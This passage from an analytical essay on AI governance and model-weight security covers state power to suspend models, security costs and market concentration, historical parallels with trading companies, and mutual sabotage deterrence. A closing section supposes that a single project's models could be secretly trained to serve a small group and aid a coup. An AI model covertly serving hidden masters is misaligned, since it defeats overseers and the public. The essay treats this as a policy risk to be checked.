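The largest loss may be developers' independence. The San Francisco judge concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the Washington ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Other developers could reasonably decide that the easiest way to protect themselves is to accept the government's terms and keep quiet.

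Keeping the best model off the market would make it harder for officials to notice, as hiding silver did in Spain, but they would still have the power to take it.

So far the risk hasn't deterred investment. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter that began the day after Commerce lifted the controls. Investors may think that Washington wants the models too much to ruin the companies that make them, or they may expect profits large enough to cover the risk.

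### Should a state be able to take control?

The strongest public argument for state control is that a government is supposed to consider the harm a model could do to outsiders, which a company has little reason to do. A government also answers to voters, and many people would rather have elected officials than company executives decide how an army fights.

Anthropic accepts part of this, saying in its statement on the June order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The disagreement is therefore mostly about process. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order arbitrary because officials had no agreed threshold for danger and acted only after the model was on sale. The secret pre-release framework that replaced the order hasn't resolved that complaint.

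Defenders of broad powers have a good argument for letting officials act first, because Congress might take two years to pass a law and a new hacking ability can appear in a month. But officials could still publish their criteria and face a judge within days afterwards. In 1952 the Supreme Court took less than two months to decide that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills.

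State control has its own dangers. One of the uses Anthropic refused was mass surveillance of Americans, and a government with unrestricted access to the best models could use them against its own citizens. Officials would also have to protect the models from foreign spies, who have broken into government networks too.

If the June order's 18-day suspension cost the owner $120 million and a misused model could do $30 billion of damage, the order was worthwhile only if it cut the chance of that damage by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Customers' losses would raise that threshold. Since Anthropic reproduced the results with models that stayed on sale, the order probably reduced the risk by much less than that. A suspension could easily be worthwhile for a model with dangerous abilities that nobody else could offer.

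## Does the cost of defence favour a few large holders?

A government can supervise AI models, or take control of them, more easily when only two or three companies hold them. Security costs could produce that concentration if large companies protect their assets more cheaply than small ones. That depends on how much of the cost rises with company size.

### Fixed costs and rising prizes

Suppose keeping out a foreign state costs $5 billion a year, whatever a company's revenue. A company with $100 billion in revenue would spend 5 per cent of it on security, while a company with $10 billion would spend 50 per cent. If each has 30 per cent of its revenue left after its other costs, only a company with at least about $16.7 billion in revenue can pay for the protection. A market worth $200 billion a year would have room for at most 12 such companies.

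In the contest model, size alone gives no advantage, because thieves try harder to steal a more valuable asset. If the asset is worth as much to the thief as to the owner, the owner spends a quarter of its value on defence, and the thief succeeds half the time. That spending is $2.5 billion for a $10 billion AI model and $25 billion for a $100 billion one.

In the earlier estimate for a one-gigawatt research site, defence costs about $4 billion a year in the middle case. Only the $0.5 billion for security staff looks fixed. The costs of the building premium, late opening and slower research all grow with the site, so the table scales them and keeps the staff cost constant. The last column adds an assumed $1 billion a year for developing secure chips and software, which a company does once, however many sites it has.

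| Site | Research budget | Security cost | Share of budget | Share with $1bn development programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | $1.2bn | $0.85bn | 71% | 154% |
| 1 gigawatt | $12bn | $4.0bn | 33% | 42% |
| 10 gigawatts | $120bn | $35.6bn | 30% | 31% |

On these assumptions, security costs are crushing for a small developer, but the largest companies would save very little by merging.

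Some SL5 design rules are also harder on small developers than the table shows. Thiergart and colleagues confine each weight enclave to one building, so a developer that rents a few thousand chips in another company's data centre would need its own walled-off section there. The highest staff tier requires a permanent vetting operation and legal advice on what an employer may ask staff. Chip makers are more likely to add a security feature for a customer who buys a million chips than for one who buys a thousand.

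Security is probably not the main reason that few companies build frontier models, though. Training costs have recently risen roughly 3.5-fold a year, so if security adds a third to a developer's costs, it raises the cost of entering the field by about as much as three months of that growth.

### The companies that brought their own guns

The best-known historical argument that large organisations gain from defending themselves comes from the Danish historian Niels Steensgaard. In the 1970s he tried to explain why the Dutch and English East India companies took over much of the trade between Asia and Europe in the seventeenth century. As Mueller and Ayello summarise his argument in *How the East was Lost*, small, independent groups of merchants had carried pepper and silk overland by caravan, paying tolls, taxes and bribes to every ruler on the way and sometimes losing their goods to robbers.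 These payments were unpredictable and cost more than the transport. Shipping the goods wasn't much cheaper in itself, but the companies had the advantage of using their own ships and soldiers, and so, in Steensgaard's phrase, "internalized the protection costs". Their directors could plan for the expense and decide whether it was worth paying.

Being large and well armed did not give the Portuguese a lasting lead in trade. They reached Asia by sea with superior naval power, but used it mainly to sell safe-conduct passes to other people's ships. The cost of defence still seems to favour large holders in one respect, since a caravan merchant with a few bales of silk could never have paid for a warship.

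The Dutch East India Company's size did not make protection cheap either. *Capital*, an essay on the company's finances, gives the historian Femme Gaastra's estimate that military costs took about a fifth of its spending in Europe and a third in Asia. Those shares are closer to the quarter in the contest model than to the very small share that a fixed cost would take of a giant company's spending. However, the company used much of this money to conquer ports, blockade competitors and enforce monopolies, so the figures overstate what it paid for protection alone.

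Historians have also questioned whether the companies won for the reason Steensgaard gave. *Evolution of Empire*, a 1991 chapter on the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean, calls his method "Institutional Darwinism" because it infers from the companies' success that they were better organised. The legal historian Ron Harris credits the business corporation, which could pool money from strangers and outlive its founders. In *The Western Conquest of the Silk Routes*, a review of Harris's book, Markovits (2022) thinks Harris hasn't ruled out violence or better navigation as explanations. If Harris is right, the large companies' advantage came from raising capital rather than guarding cargo.

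### Safer seas and unarmed ships

The economist Douglass North studied a case in which protection got cheaper for everyone. In a 1968 article on ocean shipping from 1600 to 1850, he asked why ships carried cargo so much more cheaply at the end of the period than at the beginning. His explanation went roughly like this:

1. Around 1600 the Dutch developed the flyboat, a cheap ship built to carry cargo instead of guns, which needed only a small crew.
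2. Owners could use it safely only where there were few pirates, as in the Baltic. Elsewhere they had to pay for guns and for the sailors to fire them.
3. As navies suppressed piracy, owners on other routes could switch to unarmed ships with smaller crews.

The design already existed, so North attributed most of the gain to safer seas and better organisation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1993), which awarded him a Nobel prize, summed up the article as showing that organisational changes mattered more than technical ones.

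The main rebuttal is Harley's *Ocean Freight Rates and Productivity, 1740–1913* (1988). Cotton dominated North's freight rates, which fell partly because shippers learned to pack the cotton more tightly. British rates fell only modestly before 1850, then rapidly as metal steamships took over. This criticism applies mostly to the later period, when piracy was already declining. For the earlier period, Bogart's *Clio on speed* (2018) cites work on tobacco shipped from the Chesapeake to London that attributes more than 80 per cent of the fall in freight rates to shorter stays in port, particularly through better packaging. Bogart also thinks Harley understates progress before steam, since copper plating on hulls cut freight costs between Europe and Asia by about a third.

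Kelly, Ó Gráda and Solar (2021), in *Safety at Sea during the Industrial Revolution*, write that better ships, charts and lighthouses almost halved losses on ocean routes between the 1780s and the 1820s. So the decline of piracy was one of several causes, and its share is uncertain. Reid, in *Risk, Uncertainty and the British Atlantic Merchant Ship*, notes that several scholars who accepted North's main argument still allowed that improvements in the ships themselves may have contributed.

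Even with a smaller share, North's mechanism works in the opposite direction from Steensgaard's, because navies made the seas safer for owners of one ship as well as owners of fifty. Kelly and colleagues report that in the late 1790s, when Britain was at war with France, insuring a voyage to Jamaica cost three times the peacetime rate in a convoy and six times without one. The peacetime rate was about 2.5 per cent, so a convoy saved a merchant about 7.5 per cent of the insured value, however small the cargo.

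The cost of defending AI assets favours large holders mainly when each holder has to supply its own defence. Courts protect small developers from domestic thieves almost as well as they protect large ones, but a small developer would need its own secure site to keep out foreign spies, and would struggle to afford one.

### One project or several?

Some people want governments to go further and pool AI development itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note, examines how merging Western projects would affect security.

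It finds two advantages for a merged project. There are fewer security systems that could fail, and the project has more money and closer access to the government's own expertise. But the merged project is also a more attractive target, so it may face more serious attacks, and face them sooner. A very large project could even have more weak points than several small ones, because the number of staff and buildings grows with its size.

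The contest model illustrates how these effects trade off. Suppose three companies each have an AI model that would cost $10 billion to lose and would bring a thief $2 billion. The thief has a one-in-six chance of stealing each one, so if the three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 42 per cent. This overstates the risk, because a thief who has one model gains less from the next and would spend less on stealing it. If the companies merged into one project that stood to lose $10 billion, the chance of theft would be below 42 per cent unless the thief's gain rose above $7 billion. If the project stood to lose $30 billion, the thief's gain would have to rise above $22 billion.

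A foreign state might well value the only Western project that highly. A criminal gang probably wouldn't, since it wants a model it can use, however many projects the West has. Forethought similarly expects that merging projects would do more to keep models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the most resources and would have the strongest reason to try to steal them.

One objection is that Forethought is too optimistic about separate companies. If their models are about equally good, a thief needs to steal only the worst-guarded one, so a careful company's spending does little to stop a rival state from getting the technology. With more projects, there are also more people who could leak something. This is a good argument for raising the weakest company's standards, but merging is only one way to do that.

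### A bigger target for sabotage

Keeping everything at one site helps against theft but makes sabotage more damaging. With three sites, a thief needs to breach only one, but a saboteur who wants to stop all the work has to hit all three. If a country moves its frontier research to one site, a single fire, power failure or missile could halt it, even if spare copies of the weights survive elsewhere.

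*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, bases a theory of deterrence on this threat. It argues that if one state seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that fear of this would discourage every state from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could start with spying, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and finally attack power plants or the data centres themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because a huge site in the desert would be easy to see from space and would look like a bid for dominance.

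Critics doubt that the threat would work the way nuclear deterrence does. The forecaster Peter Wildeford has argued that mutual sabotage would be unreliable, partly because states would struggle to agree on when a project becomes dangerous, or even to detect it. Radar can detect a missile launch but not an improvement in training methods. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first at a project that hasn't harmed anyone, and risk war. A project that had copied its weights and methods elsewhere could start again after an attack.

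Strong security makes the first problem worse. An SL5 site hides its work from everyone outside, including a rival government deciding whether to attack it. If that government can't tell a modest project from one close to a decisive lead, it may assume the project is close to one. A state that concentrates its work in a single secret site therefore gives rivals one obvious target and little evidence that they can safely leave it alone. The state could let foreign inspectors in, but each inspector could steal something.

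A few large sites might still be safer than either one site or dozens. Three sites would be enough to survive the loss of any one, and each could be large enough to spread the fixed costs of defence.

### Sharing the cost without merging

Small developers can avoid much of the cost of defence by building products on open-weight models instead of competing for the lead. Security costs therefore concentrate ownership of the newest models more than they concentrate the AI industry as a whole. That concentration matters little once open-weight models catch up, though catching up could take longer if leading developers stopped selling access and used their models only for research.

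Companies can also share the fixed part of the cost by developing secure chips and software in a single joint programme. If ten companies split the assumed $1 billion a year equally, the 100-megawatt developer's security bill would fall from 154 per cent of its research budget to 79 per cent, which is still too much. A one-gigawatt developer's bill would fall to 34 per cent, almost the same percentage as for a company ten times its size.

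Some of this sharing has begun. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their cross-industry draft as an addition to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what it would have to add. IAPS wants a standard for AI data centres that starts with current best practice and later rises to the level needed against states. Companies that met it could prove their security to investors, insurers and customers. Nevo wants the government to pay for moving government tamper-protection technology into ordinary chip design, and to license some of it to industry.

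The next step would be for small developers to rent secure space. A developer that needed an SL5 site for two months of training could share one with others, much as it shares an ordinary cloud data centre now. Nevo's pilot sites would take in only finished models, so they wouldn't help a small company train one. Sharing would bring some of the risks of merging, because ten developers in one building would depend on the same guards and be a more valuable target than any one of them alone. Each would also want its models strongly isolated from its competitors'.

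Small merchants used insurance to spread the risk of losses at sea. Kelly and colleagues cite Adrian Leonard, who found that London premiums on European routes fell from about 8 per cent around 1600 to under 2 per cent by 1760, and credited a larger and more competitive insurance market. Insuring a model is harder because insurers have no record of past thefts from which to set a price, and because a payout would compensate the developer without stopping the thief from using the model.

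### Antitrust law

Competitors who cooperate on security risk breaching American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain competition. A promise among rivals to delay a model until all of them have better security could look like an agreement to slow down together. Sharing technical information about attacks is much safer. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 1984 law also limits the damages courts can award against companies that register a joint research venture with the government, and a shared programme for secure chips could qualify.

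Standards carry a different risk, because large companies can write rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, decided by the Supreme Court in 1988, steel-pipe makers had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members who voted to keep plastic electrical pipe out of its model code. The Court held that the steel-pipe makers were not immune from antitrust liability. A frontier AI standard that required a private shielded building, when rented space would protect the weights equally well, could also shut out small developers. A government that sets the standard itself avoids the antitrust problem, though it will still hear mostly from the largest companies.

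### Who watches a single project?

Forethought's main objection to merging AI projects is that it would concentrate power. With several projects, each company has rivals with the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. Each company also has to sell its best models or lose customers to a rival that will. A single project would face neither check. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent institutions to resist if either misused its power. At the extreme, someone could train the project's models to secretly serve a small group, and nobody outside would have the skill and access to find out. Forethought thinks centralising would make a coup easier, and its tentative best guess is that it would do more harm than good.

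Supporters of fewer holders can reply that outsiders could oversee them more easily. A regulator with 30 qualified inspectors could place ten in each of three companies, but only one in each of 30. Fewer holders also mean fewer copies of dangerous models and a better chance of noticing when one goes missing. This argument is strongest for cutting 30 holders to three. Cutting three to one improves inspection little, and it removes the last rivals who might notice what the inspectors miss. Inspectors also need to be independent, and officials who run a national project, or rely on it for intelligence and weapons, have little reason to report its faults.

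A single project could carry out the largest training runs but be banned from selling anything, while competing companies adapted its models and sold access to them. Only one expensive secure site would be needed, and customers would still have a choice of suppliers. But the companies selling access would need copies of the weights or a fast connection to the site that holds them, which brings back some of the risk of theft. Political rules, rather than competition, would limit the project, and Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring those rules once it had become powerful enough.
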